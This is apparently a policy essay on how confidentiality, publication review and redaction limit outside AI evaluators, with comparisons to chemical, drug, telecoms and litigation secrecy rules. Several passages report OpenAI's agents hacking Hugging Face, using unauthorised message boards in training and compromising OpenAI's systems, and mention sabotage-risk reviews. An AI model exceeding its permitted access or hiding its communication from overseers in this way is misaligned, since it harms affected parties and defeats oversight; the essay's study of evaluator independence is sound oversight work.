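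## What do confidentiality terms cost evaluators in independence?

Evaluators have published conclusions that developers disliked, but developers have removed much of the evidence behind some of those conclusions. Confidentiality terms reduce independence most when the evaluator is new to the work, takes the developer's money, or needs its goodwill to be invited back.

### What evaluators sign

Developers would not show outsiders an unreleased model without a non-disclosure agreement, but these agreements can cover far more than trade secrets. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, confidential information includes any knowledge an evaluator gains about the company's business, technology or research, whether or not a rival could profit from it. An evaluator that learned the company had skipped a safety test would have to keep quiet. The agreement's terms are also confidential,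 so the evaluator can't tell readers how much the company has restricted it.

The excerpts do allow an evaluator to disclose what a law or court order requires, as long as it tries to keep the disclosure narrow. A statute could therefore require evaluators to report certain dangers to a regulator despite a contract like this.

Publication review lets the developer read a draft before it is published. OpenAI checks drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and a company that knows its own systems can catch mistakes. But OpenAI could also refuse or delay the written approval its contracts required, and the published contract excerpts set no deadline for an answer. Delay matters because a warning about a model is much less useful once the model has been on sale for three months. The excerpts allow evaluators to publish results from publicly released versions, but results from a model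 that OpenAI uses only internally stay restricted.

Redaction is narrower, because the developer removes particular passages and leaves the rest. Sato, who works at METR, publicly listed what METR had cut from its report on OpenAI's GPT-5. The cuts included details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some background on an interim report shared with OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought OpenAI's review was reasonable for a public report that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". An evaluation required by law would be formal oversight, so his defence would not extend to it. A developer could also leave a worrying conclusion in place but redact the examples that would persuade readers of it.

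Company observers can stop an evaluator from copying a document or browsing unrelated files. They also learn which questions the evaluator is pursuing, and staff may speak less freely in front of a colleague who will report back.

A broad ban on working for rivals could stop the few qualified organisations from evaluating more than one developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month. A ban that applied to whole organisations would rule out that kind of comparison, but one that applied only to individuals would allow it if METR had enough staff to assign different people to each company.

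### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised "editorial independence", according to Reuters. The open letter on embedding evaluators, backed by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, responded to these offers by setting conditions for the companies to meet first. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) described the conditions as demanding.

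On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the negotiations. According to Stan's (2026) summary, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, they said the companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, weeks after their promises. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

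Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its work. Evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. It kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed secret details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

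The story relies on unnamed sources, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of it. A right to approve a report is editorial control, even if the company intends it to be temporary. OpenAI's reply describes looser terms than the excerpts from its 2025 contract, so either its position had changed or it offers different terms to different evaluators.

Both companies could also keep their September promises while cutting a lot of material from evaluators' reports. Amodei's promise, as Reuters reported it, concerned key findings, and an evaluator can publish a finding even after a company cuts most of the evidence for it.

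The overlap between secrets and facts about risk can lead to arguments and redactions, according to Reuters. Suppose a developer invented an architecture that let its model reason without writing anything down. The design would be a valuable secret, and the fact that nobody could read the model's reasoning would be an important safety finding. An evaluator might be able to report the finding without describing the design, but any rival would learn from the report that such a design was possible.

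Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its terms for METR. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, quotes the company as saying it can't veto publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing what was in them. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, which would be much harder with an observer in the room.

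These terms are much better than the ones Reuters described, but Anthropic has not promised them to everyone. Its first embedded evaluator was Faculty, Accenture's AI arm. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays for that work and said, when it announced the arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better. If Faculty counts as one of the new firms, Anthropic controls both its fee and the text it publishes. Anthropic says evaluators need to be independent, and that they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

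### The terms of the Hugging Face inquiry

The inquiry into how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face shows how much a developer can control without editing the conclusions. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research carried it out in three visits totaling six days. They published the terms and their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026.

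The evaluators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work on the premises that evening. The agreement limited them to seven questions. One of these, included at OpenAI's request, was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. That was a reasonable question, though the answer could shift some blame from the model to the test.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. This is the week of data that Senator Blumenthal complained about. The period left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, as well as the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. The agreement also excluded:

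- how the behaviour arose during training
- whether it was part of a wider pattern
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how much damage the agents did to security
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were any good

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR called for outside experts in such inquiries to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In this case the investigators could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and says it also closed it to its own researchers. They could ask for datasets but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

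OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms in general, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI included more than 100 raw extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased other extracts and marked places where they weren't sure what the agent had meant. OpenAI also removed some figures on the length of the transcripts, part of one agent's chosen name, and some background on how it had trained and used the main model.

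The limit of 30 extracts is hard to justify as a defence against distillation. Muennighoff and colleagues trained their student model on 1,000 complete traces, so another 70 or so fragments about hacking would have been almost no use to someone trying to copy the model. The raw text might reveal something about how OpenAI trains its models to reason. That would be a better reason for the limit, but harder for outsiders to check. Cutting material about the model's training background is easier to defend as protecting a trade secret, but that material could have helped explain why the model behaved as it did.

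The investigators stated at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". They had worked with OpenAI to find a description of the redactions that both sides could accept. OpenAI also made other comments on the draft, and the investigators revised it for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

In a footnote, METR explained why an investigator might go easy on a company even when no clause requires it. METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and it worried that a harsh report would discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next incident. The investigators wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers can't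 tell which sentences they softened.

OpenAI provided more data than the agreement required. For the first two visits, it provided about 285 transcripts that it had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators' second private report described the gaps this left. OpenAI then invited them back and gave them more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300, all with the agents' raw reasoning. It told them that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no evidence to the contrary. They thought the additional data greatly strengthened the report. This suggests that evaluators gain some bargaining power from being free to publish what data they lacked, because a company may prefer filling a gap to having it made public.

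That power is limited when the gap lies outside the agreed scope. The statement about redactions can be accurate even if the evaluation leaves the most important question, why the models behaved this way, unanswered. A developer doesn't need to redact findings it never let anyone look for, so the scope of an evaluation deserves at least as much scrutiny as the redactions.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

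Anthropic has also let METR review the company's own reports. METR reads the full version and publishes its opinion, including its view of the redactions in the public version. The practice dates to October 2025. Anthropic shared drafts of a pilot report with and without redactions that month, and METR commented on the redaction decisions, according to METR (2025).

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to do serious harm by sabotage. METR read five passages missing from the public version. It also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

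METR has used this access to disagree in public. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was low, but judged the evidence in the company's February report inadequate. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published both its original review and an updated one, explaining the differences. In its November review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that review too, but evidently did not use this power to remove the criticism.

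METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published the same day, fared worse because of Anthropic's heavy redactions. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. The redactions prevented outside experts from helping. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Outsiders cannot repeat an analysis without seeing the evidence it used.

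METR wrote that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which also fits poorly with the narrow categories the company had announced three weeks earlier. The older terms may still have applied, because METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an earlier risk assessment exercise that ran from August to October.

| METR's work | What the company could cut | What METR told readers about the cuts |
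| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage review, March 2026 (Anthropic) | Passages of its own public report | It had read five passages the public could not |
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 (four companies) | Non-public evidence about itself | No unmarked cut mattered to the conclusions |
| Hugging Face inquiry, August 2026 (OpenAI) | Any non-public information, apart from general scope and terms | No unmarked cut mattered to the conclusions |
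| Research acceleration, November 2026 (Anthropic) | Any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence was missing; a table listed what METR could and could not discuss |

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. The most heavily redacted assessment was the one that looked most closely at how a company does its research. Deeper access will probably lead to more redaction, because the evidence will contain more secrets.

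METR is also unusually well placed to publish criticism of developers. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations, though they give it free use of their models, worth roughly $400,000 in the Hugging Face inquiry. A commercial firm with a fee at stake and a sign-off clause in its contract would find it much harder to report that its client's evidence was inadequate.

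### Would marking the cuts be enough?

The easiest remedy is to mark every redaction and describe what kind of information is missing. OpenAI and Anthropic already accept a version of this, but METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the secret.

A mark also tells readers less than it might seem to. Suppose that one report in five contains a finding that would embarrass the developer. Suppose too that the developer cuts heavily in 30% of the harmless reports, to protect real secrets, and in 60% of the embarrassing ones. If a reader sees a heavily cut report, the chance that it hides something embarrassing is

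(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 33%

The mark has raised the reader's estimate from 20% to 33%, which is not much to act on. Now suppose the evaluator may also say whether it thinks the cuts were justified, and that it objects to 5% of the heavily cut harmless reports and 70% of the heavily cut embarrassing ones. If it objects, the chance becomes

(0.12 × 0.7) / (0.12 × 0.7 + 0.24 × 0.05) ≈ 88%

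The numbers are invented, but readers will usually learn far more from an evaluator's opinion of a cut than from the cut itself. METR's right to give that opinion may therefore be the most valuable of the terms Anthropic announced in October. Every embedded evaluator should have this right, including the new firms. It only works if evaluators are willing to object, and the footnote in the Hugging Face report gives some reason to doubt that they are.

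### A second reader for the full text

METR could vouch for Anthropic's reports because it had read material the public had not seen. Someone could do the same for METR's reports by reading the full version and confirming that the conclusions follow from the evidence. Other METR staff can't always do this, because confidentiality rules also restrict what they can see. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects developers well, but it also prevents most of METR's staff from challenging the analysis.

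A second reader of the unredacted report could be another evaluator or a government testing institute. Each reader adds a small risk of a leak, but reading one report on the developer's premises exposes much less than months of embedded work. The EU's AI Office and the auditors in Illinois will have legal rights to see unredacted material, so under those laws the state has less need to negotiate for a second reader.

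### Expiry dates and waiting periods

Confidentiality could end on a fixed date. The contract excerpts from OpenAI include a two-year limit, but trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. A developer will probably call most of the technical evidence in an evaluation a trade secret, so the limit would mainly release the less sensitive material.

A firmer limit would often cost developers little. Amodei estimated that costs fall fourfold each year. At that rate, a secret that saves $110 million on a model today would save about $7 million on an equally good one in two years. It could still save a rival far more if the method also worked on the larger models being built by then and nobody else had found it. In that case, the developer could ask for an extension and give its reasons.

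An expiry date on confidentiality would not help people decide whether to trust a model now. Even with no expiry date to wait for, METR's review of the August report appeared 113 days after the date of the models it described. The main benefit would be deterrence, because a developer might hesitate to make needless cuts if it knew they would become public.

Waiting periods address a different worry, that an evaluator will take what they learned to a rival. At the same rate of progress, the cost of building a given model would halve during a six-month wait, and much of what the evaluator remembered would no longer give the rival an advantage. But if the developer pays the evaluator during the wait, the evaluator spends half a year on the payroll of the company they have just judged, and if nobody pays, experienced researchers will avoid the work. A pooled fund would be better, and the restriction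 should apply only to people who saw training methods, not to everyone who tested a finished model.

### Who should settle a disputed cut?

Evaluators and developers currently settle disputes over redactions between themselves, and the developer usually has the final say. A neutral arbiter could read the disputed passage and decide whether a rival could use it, and whether different wording would keep the finding while hiding the method. The arbiter would need a short deadline, since delay favours the developer, and enough technical knowledge to recognise a technique already common in the field.

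A company's own governance is a poor substitute for outside oversight. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so, according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The trust could usefully ask for reviews, but someone outside the company's structure would be a more credible judge of its redactions.

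Arbitration is difficult while access is voluntary, because a developer that dislikes the rulings can stop inviting evaluators. The same threat influenced the investigators' judgement at OpenAI. A law requiring access would largely remove that threat, particularly if someone other than the developer chose and paid the evaluator. Developers would still have secrets worth protecting, but evaluators could dispute each redaction without fear of losing access.

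## How have other industries handled the same objections?

Chemical, drug, telecoms and software companies have all objected to showing or releasing material they regard as secret. Usually a regulator, a court or a government-backed centre saw the material anyway, under rules limiting who else could see it. Secrecy claims often shrank when someone with the power to reject them checked them. Published accounts of these cases don't describe an inspector leaking secrets to a rival, but none of the companies was protecting anything quite like a frontier model's weights.

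### Chemical secrets under review

The US Toxic Substances Control Act requires chemical companies to send the EPA information about their products. A company can claim that some of this information is confidential, including a chemical's identity, which a rival might use to make the same product. The agency still sees everything, and the claim only limits what the agency may publish.

Amendments to the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) passed in June 2016 made the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) check companies' confidentiality claims. According to EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*, the agency has 90 days to rule on any claim to hide the identity of a chemical already on the market. It must also rule on a representative sample of at least 25% of most other claims. EPA notes that it must explain any rejection and that the company can appeal to a federal court. If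 the agency accepts a claim to hide a chemical's identity, the public gets a generic name and a reference number.

| Cumulative figures | Final rulings | Approved in full | Rejected in full | Split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earliest published | 572 | 523 (91%) | 15 (3%), including 10 still open to appeal | 34 (6%) |
| January 2021 | 1,581 | 882 (56%) | 602 (38%) | 97 (6%) |
| April 2025 | 10,693 | 6,483 (61%) | 3,042 (28%) | 1,168 (11%) |

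The first row comes from National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics*, and the second from an EPA page archived that month. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, thought the early approvals looked like rubber-stamping. It complained that the agency had justified 608 approvals with the same sentence, which said only that the submission met the legal requirements.

Between the first count and January 2021, the agency approved only about 36% of claims in full. Reviewers may have become stricter, or the mix of claims may have changed. By April 2025, the agency had rejected claims at least in part in 39% of the cases it had ruled on, and companies had withdrawn all their claims in another 573 cases.

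A company can lose a claim to a real secret by failing to justify it properly, so a rejected claim is not necessarily dishonest. Most of the chemical companies' claims survived, so secrecy claims in that industry were usually not a pretext. But if AI developers' redactions were about as reliable as these claims, roughly four in ten redacted documents would hide something the law did not protect. The figure could be higher in California, where developers know that nobody routinely checks.

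The review is also slow. The agency lists 17,364 cases as still under review, which can't be right, because it reports 25,027 cases in total and 17,507 finished, leaving 7,520. Either number is a large backlog for a process with a 90-day deadline. Because of computer problems, the agency sent out only 254 of 520 rulings on chemical identities in 2024. A chemical stays off the public list until the agency has rejected the claim and the time for an appeal has passed, so the company benefits from delay.

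### Drug trial reports

Companies that want to sell a medicine throughout the EU send the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reports on their trials and safety tests. Others can request those reports under the EU's rules on public access to documents. PTC Therapeutics and the drug maker MSD went to court to stop the agency from granting such requests. One case concerned a clinical study report on PTC's Translarna, a drug for a very rare disease, and the other concerned five toxicology reports on Bravecto, MSD's veterinary medicine (Sidley, *Highest European Court Confirms No Presumption of Confidentiality Over Documents*, 2020).

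According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, both companies claimed the reports were entirely confidential. They argued that even a mixture of published and unpublished data could give a competitor a "roadmap" for developing a similar product faster. xAI made much the same argument about its training data. The IPKat's *The right of public to access documents* (2020) notes that the agency had reviewed the reports and accepted only a very small portion as confidential. It planned to release the rest only after the medicines were on the market.

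The Court ruled for the agency in January 2020. It rejected the roadmap argument and held that a company must identify a concrete and reasonably foreseeable risk to its commercial interests, according to Allen & Overy's *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*. The Court's own adviser had recommended presuming that trial data was confidential (HAI's *A busy week at the Court of Justice*). Four other drug companies had brought similar cases, and some of the companies withdrew them.

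The companies failed to show that publication would hurt them, but the ruling does not prove it was harmless, since a rival that learned something useful would have had no reason to announce it. Drug companies can also rely on patents, whereas an AI developer that keeps a method secret generally gives up the chance to patent it, because a patent requires publication.

The argument was about publishing the full reports, which the EMA already had because companies had to submit them to get a medicine approved. AI developers are still negotiating over whether outsiders can see the equivalent material at all.

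### Britain's inspection of Huawei

Britain worried that equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, could make its phone networks vulnerable to spying or sabotage. In 2010, Huawei agreed to set up a centre in Britain where its employees would help representatives of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, examine its equipment and software (Fortune, 2019).

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes the centre as a facility in Banbury belonging to Huawei's British subsidiary. Huawei also paid for it. But the staff were security experts independent of the company, and the head of the government's National Cyber Security Centre chaired the board that oversaw the work, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. Staff generally needed Developed Vetting, the British government's most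 detailed security clearance.

Huawei could therefore let vetted outsiders study its source code in a building it owned, but one remaining worry was what a spy agency might do with the results. In *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019), a blogger at The Shape of Code asked whether GCHQ could use flaws in the code to spy on people. He had no evidence that GCHQ did this, but an AI developer could reasonably ask the same about a government tester who learns how to get past a model's safeguards.

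The board published harsh reports. In 2019, it said it could offer "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment. It blamed the defects on poor engineering, and British officials did not attribute them to the Chinese state, according to the South China Morning Post.

Huawei also couldn't prove that the code it submitted was the code running in its equipment. The centre tried to check by building the software from the source code, but Capacity Media reported that this had worked reliably for only one of the four products the centre studied in depth. AI evaluators have the same problem when they can't confirm that customers get the model they tested.

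Huawei's cyber security evaluation centre in Britain published findings that embarrassed Huawei, which was paying for it. Huawei probably tolerated this because it wanted to keep selling to British networks, and because a government official chaired the board that reported on the centre's work. Anthropic's payments to Faculty would be less worrying if someone outside Anthropic had similar control over Faculty's reports.

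### Secrets in lawsuits

American courts regularly have to let one company's lawyers see another company's secrets. They do this with a protective order, which sorts documents by sensitivity and limits who can read each kind. In lawsuits that authors brought against OpenAI, the Southern District of New York's *Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) has an ordinary confidential category, a stricter one called "attorneys' eyes only", and a separate category for source code. A party can use the stricter category only when disclosure would create a substantial risk of serious harm that milder restrictions couldn't avoid.

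The orders also restrict access according to people's jobs. In the newspapers' cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) lets each party name up to five of its own lawyers to read attorneys'-eyes-only material, provided none has a role in which they could use it to make competitive or editorial decisions. Generally, only outside lawyers and experts can see deals with third parties, such as licences. An access law could similarly restrict evaluators who work with rival developers.

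### The room where lawyers searched OpenAI's data

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on Times articles without permission, and in February 2024 it requested documents about that use. OpenAI would not hand over its training data, but it agreed to let the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts inspect it at its San Francisco offices or another secure location. A judge in the Southern District of New York approved the inspection rules on 4 October 2024 (*Stipulation and Order Re*, 2024).

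| Subject | What the rules required |
| --- | --- |
| People | OpenAI got each name five business days before that person's first review. Everyone signed a confidentiality agreement, showed photo identification and signed a log on each visit. |
| Devices | No phones, cameras, drives or outside computers in the room. Inspectors used a secured laptop connected to the machine holding the data. |
| Notes | Inspectors could record search hits, file sizes and match scores on a separate computer, but could not copy the data or encrypt their notes. They took the notes away at the end of the day under supervision. |
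| Copies | Inspectors could request limited excerpts for court papers. OpenAI had seven business days to supply them or object, then the two sides had to meet within three. If they still disagreed, the court could decide. |
| Software | Inspectors could ask for extra tools seven days ahead, and OpenAI could not unreasonably refuse. |
| Monitoring | OpenAI could watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying. It also had to provide a nearby room with internet access where nobody watched. |

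Microsoft later accepted nearly identical rules for its own data in the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025). Anthropic agreed to a similar arrangement with authors suing it in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025).

The terms given to lawyers suing OpenAI for damages are better in some ways than those evaluators have had. OpenAI let the lawyers take notes, while Illinois will let developers forbid auditors to do so. The court rules also set deadlines for OpenAI's answers, which its 2025 evaluator contracts did not, and gave the final decision to a judge.

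### How the inspection went

The inspection worked, but slowly. In a joint letter to the court on 1 November 2024, the Times and the other newspapers reported that they had found millions of their works in the data after 27 person-days of inspection, and that they were "nowhere near done".

The plaintiffs complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and said OpenAI had refused to install some software and had shut down searches in progress. In the same letter, OpenAI blamed the plaintiffs' experts for overloading the system with badly formed searches. It said they had made hundreds of irrelevant software requests, including some for programs that did not exist. It also said it had built them a powerful machine to search several hundred terabytes of text, and that the disruptions stopped once they managed their searches properly.

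Later that month, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results that the plaintiffs had stored on one of two virtual machines. *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* (Yadav, 2024) described the erasure as accidental and reported that the plaintiffs had to redo weeks of work. Law360 reported that OpenAI disputed the plaintiffs' account.

The newspapers now say that the inspection was largely unnecessary. In July 2026, they asked the court to punish OpenAI for blocking their access to evidence (Associated Press, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI had told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search the training data efficiently. The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that it had already searched for their articles, and that this emerged only when they questioned an OpenAI witness for a second time in April 2026. Much of the witness's testimony is blacked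 out in the public version of their motion, so outsiders can't judge how much he conceded.

OpenAI replied in August that the newspapers were trying to "rewrite history" and that it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on the process, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

Whoever is right, the company under inspection controlled the room, the machines and the information about what its tools could do. An access law that uses supervised rooms should let a neutral technician run them, or at least check the developer's explanation when something fails.

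### When judges checked the claims

OpenAI also resisted giving the newspapers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, mainly on the grounds of its users' privacy. The judge found "multiple layers of protection", including the removal of identifying details and the attorneys'-eyes-only rule, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. OpenAI then produced the conversations with 19 billion redactions, about a thousand per conversation. The News Plaintiffs quote the judge as calling the redacted conversations "unusable". In March 2026, she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

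A California judge went further than the New York court on training data. In January 2025, he ordered OpenAI to give a group of authors the complete version of a dataset used to train GPT-4, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). OpenAI had offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more, and had argued that full production would put the data on a less secure system. The judge kept the dataset's size and technical details sealed and required a new security plan to protect it from hackers. He accepted security as a reason to control how the data moved, but not as a reason to withhold it.

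Meta's secrecy claim in a similar lawsuit did much worse. It asked Judge Vince Chhabria to seal large parts of both sides' briefs. He called the request "preposterous" and found only one possible exception, a document title, which he also doubted. In his order, reproduced in *Told You Once Already* (2025), he concluded that Meta wanted to avoid bad publicity, not to keep useful information from competitors. He warned that he would unseal everything if Meta made another unreasonably broad request, and Meta then filed a narrower one, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After rebuke of making "preposterous" request for sealing* (2025).

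Meta's request is one example, chosen because it was so bad, so it can't show how often AI developers exaggerate. The chemical figures are a better guide to what routine checking would find. Still, Meta quickly narrowed its claim once a judge threatened to reject all of it.

### Where the comparison with weights fails

These cases provide little evidence about whether inspectors could safely hold a model's weights. A thief copying fast enough to take a one-terabyte model in under 12 days would need more than nine years to copy 300 terabytes of OpenAI's training data. The weights would also fit on a single portable drive, so the ban on drives in the inspection room would matter far more for weights than for training data.

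Model weights are also more useful to a thief on their own than a phone network's code or a drug company's trial report. The thief needs only processors to use the weights, but would still need factories and customers to exploit the code, and regulators' approval to sell a competing product based on the trial report.

Court orders protect secrets mainly by threatening to punish recipients who leak them. A lawyer who leaked a rival's source code could face punishment from the judge and lose their career. That threat would not deter a foreign intelligence service, which would try to steal the lawyer's files or recruit one of the experts. The security plan in the California case was meant to stop hackers, but no public test shows whether it would stop a capable state.

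Huawei's centre is the closest comparison, because its staff had high-level security clearance. Clearance makes it harder for a state to plant or recruit an inspector, but it doesn't secure the inspector's computers. It is also unclear how hard any state tried to steal Huawei's code from the centre, so the lack of a reported theft is weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

These comparisons are more useful for training data, code and internal reports. Developers have already let opposing lawyers search their training data, and Charnock and colleagues would reserve access to that data for evaluators with the deepest access. An evaluator checking a data filter could run searches on the developer's machines and take away counts, much as the newspapers' experts did.

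Speed is a problem for all of these arrangements. More than seven months passed between the Times's first requests and the agreement on inspection rules, although OpenAI says it offered essentially the same rules months earlier. The case covers models up to GPT-4o. On 2 November, publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether it needs a trial (Rijo 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*), and OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator who gets a few weeks with a model before its release can't wait for a process that takes months.

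Frontier AI has one advantage over chemicals in that there are few companies to check. The EPA received about eight cases a day between June 2016 and April 2025. A handful of frontier developers publishing several safety reports a year would produce far fewer disputed redactions, so a small technical staff could realistically rule on each one within days.

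## When is an objection genuine, and when does it protect an incumbent?

An objection to outside access is genuine if the access would harm the developer even when the evaluator finds nothing wrong. If refusing would mainly help an established market leader avoid scrutiny or competition, the objection protects an incumbent. Outsiders can often check whether the claimed harm is real, though they can seldom see the developer's motive.

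### Why a silent company is hard to judge

In 1983, the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia published a mathematical model of a firm that knows its own quality and can either disclose it or keep quiet. If disclosure were free, outsiders would assume the worst of any firm that kept quiet, so nearly every firm would disclose. Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure, such as the help it gives to rivals. Some firms with decent news then keep quiet to avoid the cost, and outsiders can't tell them apart from firms with bad news.

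Suppose a firm's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and disclosure costs *c*. Outsiders value a firm that discloses at its true quality, and a silent firm at the average quality of all silent firms. If every firm below some threshold *t* keeps quiet, that average is *t*/2. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*

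If *c* is 0.1, the worst fifth of firms, those with a quality below 0.2, stay silent. If *c* is 0.5, the threshold is 1, and even the best firms stay silent.

If disclosure costs 0.1, outsiders value every silent firm at 0.1. A firm with a quality of 0.15 would disclose for free, but paying the cost would leave it with 0.05, less than it gets by staying silent. A firm with a quality of 0.05 would stay silent even if disclosure were free. So half of the silent firms are avoiding a real cost and half are hiding low quality, and all of them can give the same explanation.

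Firms with bad news also have a reason to exaggerate the cost of disclosure. If outsiders believe that *c* is 0.5, they value a silent firm at 0.5 instead of 0.1, because they think good firms are silent too. But if a safeguard cuts the cost from 0.5 to 0.1, the best 80% of firms will disclose and only the worst 20% will still refuse. Outsiders therefore learn much more from a refusal once a good safeguard is on offer.

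Verrecchia's model assumes that outsiders know the cost of disclosure and think less of firms that stay silent. Neither assumption is safe for AI. In August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report that admitted several failures, and those failures made headlines. Rivals that had published nothing comparable about their own safeguards got no such headlines. A developer with a better safety record than its rivals could therefore look worse by being open. Granting access is also riskier than disclosure in the model, because the developer doesn't know what an evaluator will find.

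### Four tests

Four questions help an outsider estimate the cost and look for hidden bad news:

1. Does the developer already share the same thing with contractors, customers or cloud companies?
2. How much risk would the evaluator add to that?
3. Does the objection go away when someone offers a safeguard?
4. Would a passage the developer wants to cut help a rival, or only embarrass the developer?

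Each answer is only evidence. A developer may share something with a contractor by mistake, or reject a safeguard because it doesn't work.

### What contractors already see

Anthropic uses outside vendors whose workers talk to its models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on the Risk Report, about 50,000 people had this access between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated around 133 million exchanges. The filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on these conversations.

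The vendors vetted the workers, and many of them had no screening that could stop the people the filters were meant to stop. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so nobody was reviewing the conversations. After discovering the gap, Anthropic had another model search every message the workers had sent. This left 62 high-risk transcripts after Anthropic excluded its own teams' conversations and deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, but says the discovery makes it more likely that other gaps remain undiscovered.

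The missing filters were a mistake, so it would be unfair to treat them as something Anthropic accepted. But Anthropic did choose to let tens of thousands of people it had not vetted talk to its models at length. The 20,000-transcript evaluation used as an example for distillation would equal about 0.015% of those people's exchanges, or about 1% if each transcript contained 64 responses. Anthropic would struggle to argue that giving this much extra text to an evaluator it had vetted itself would add much to the risk of copying.

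The comparison is less useful for deeper access. People who rate answers do not read internal messages or training plans, so the 50,000 workers provide almost no evidence about whether embedded evaluators would leak methods. Their conversations are also a poor guide to the risk of giving an evaluator access to a model that never refuses, since the filters are separate from a model's refusal training.

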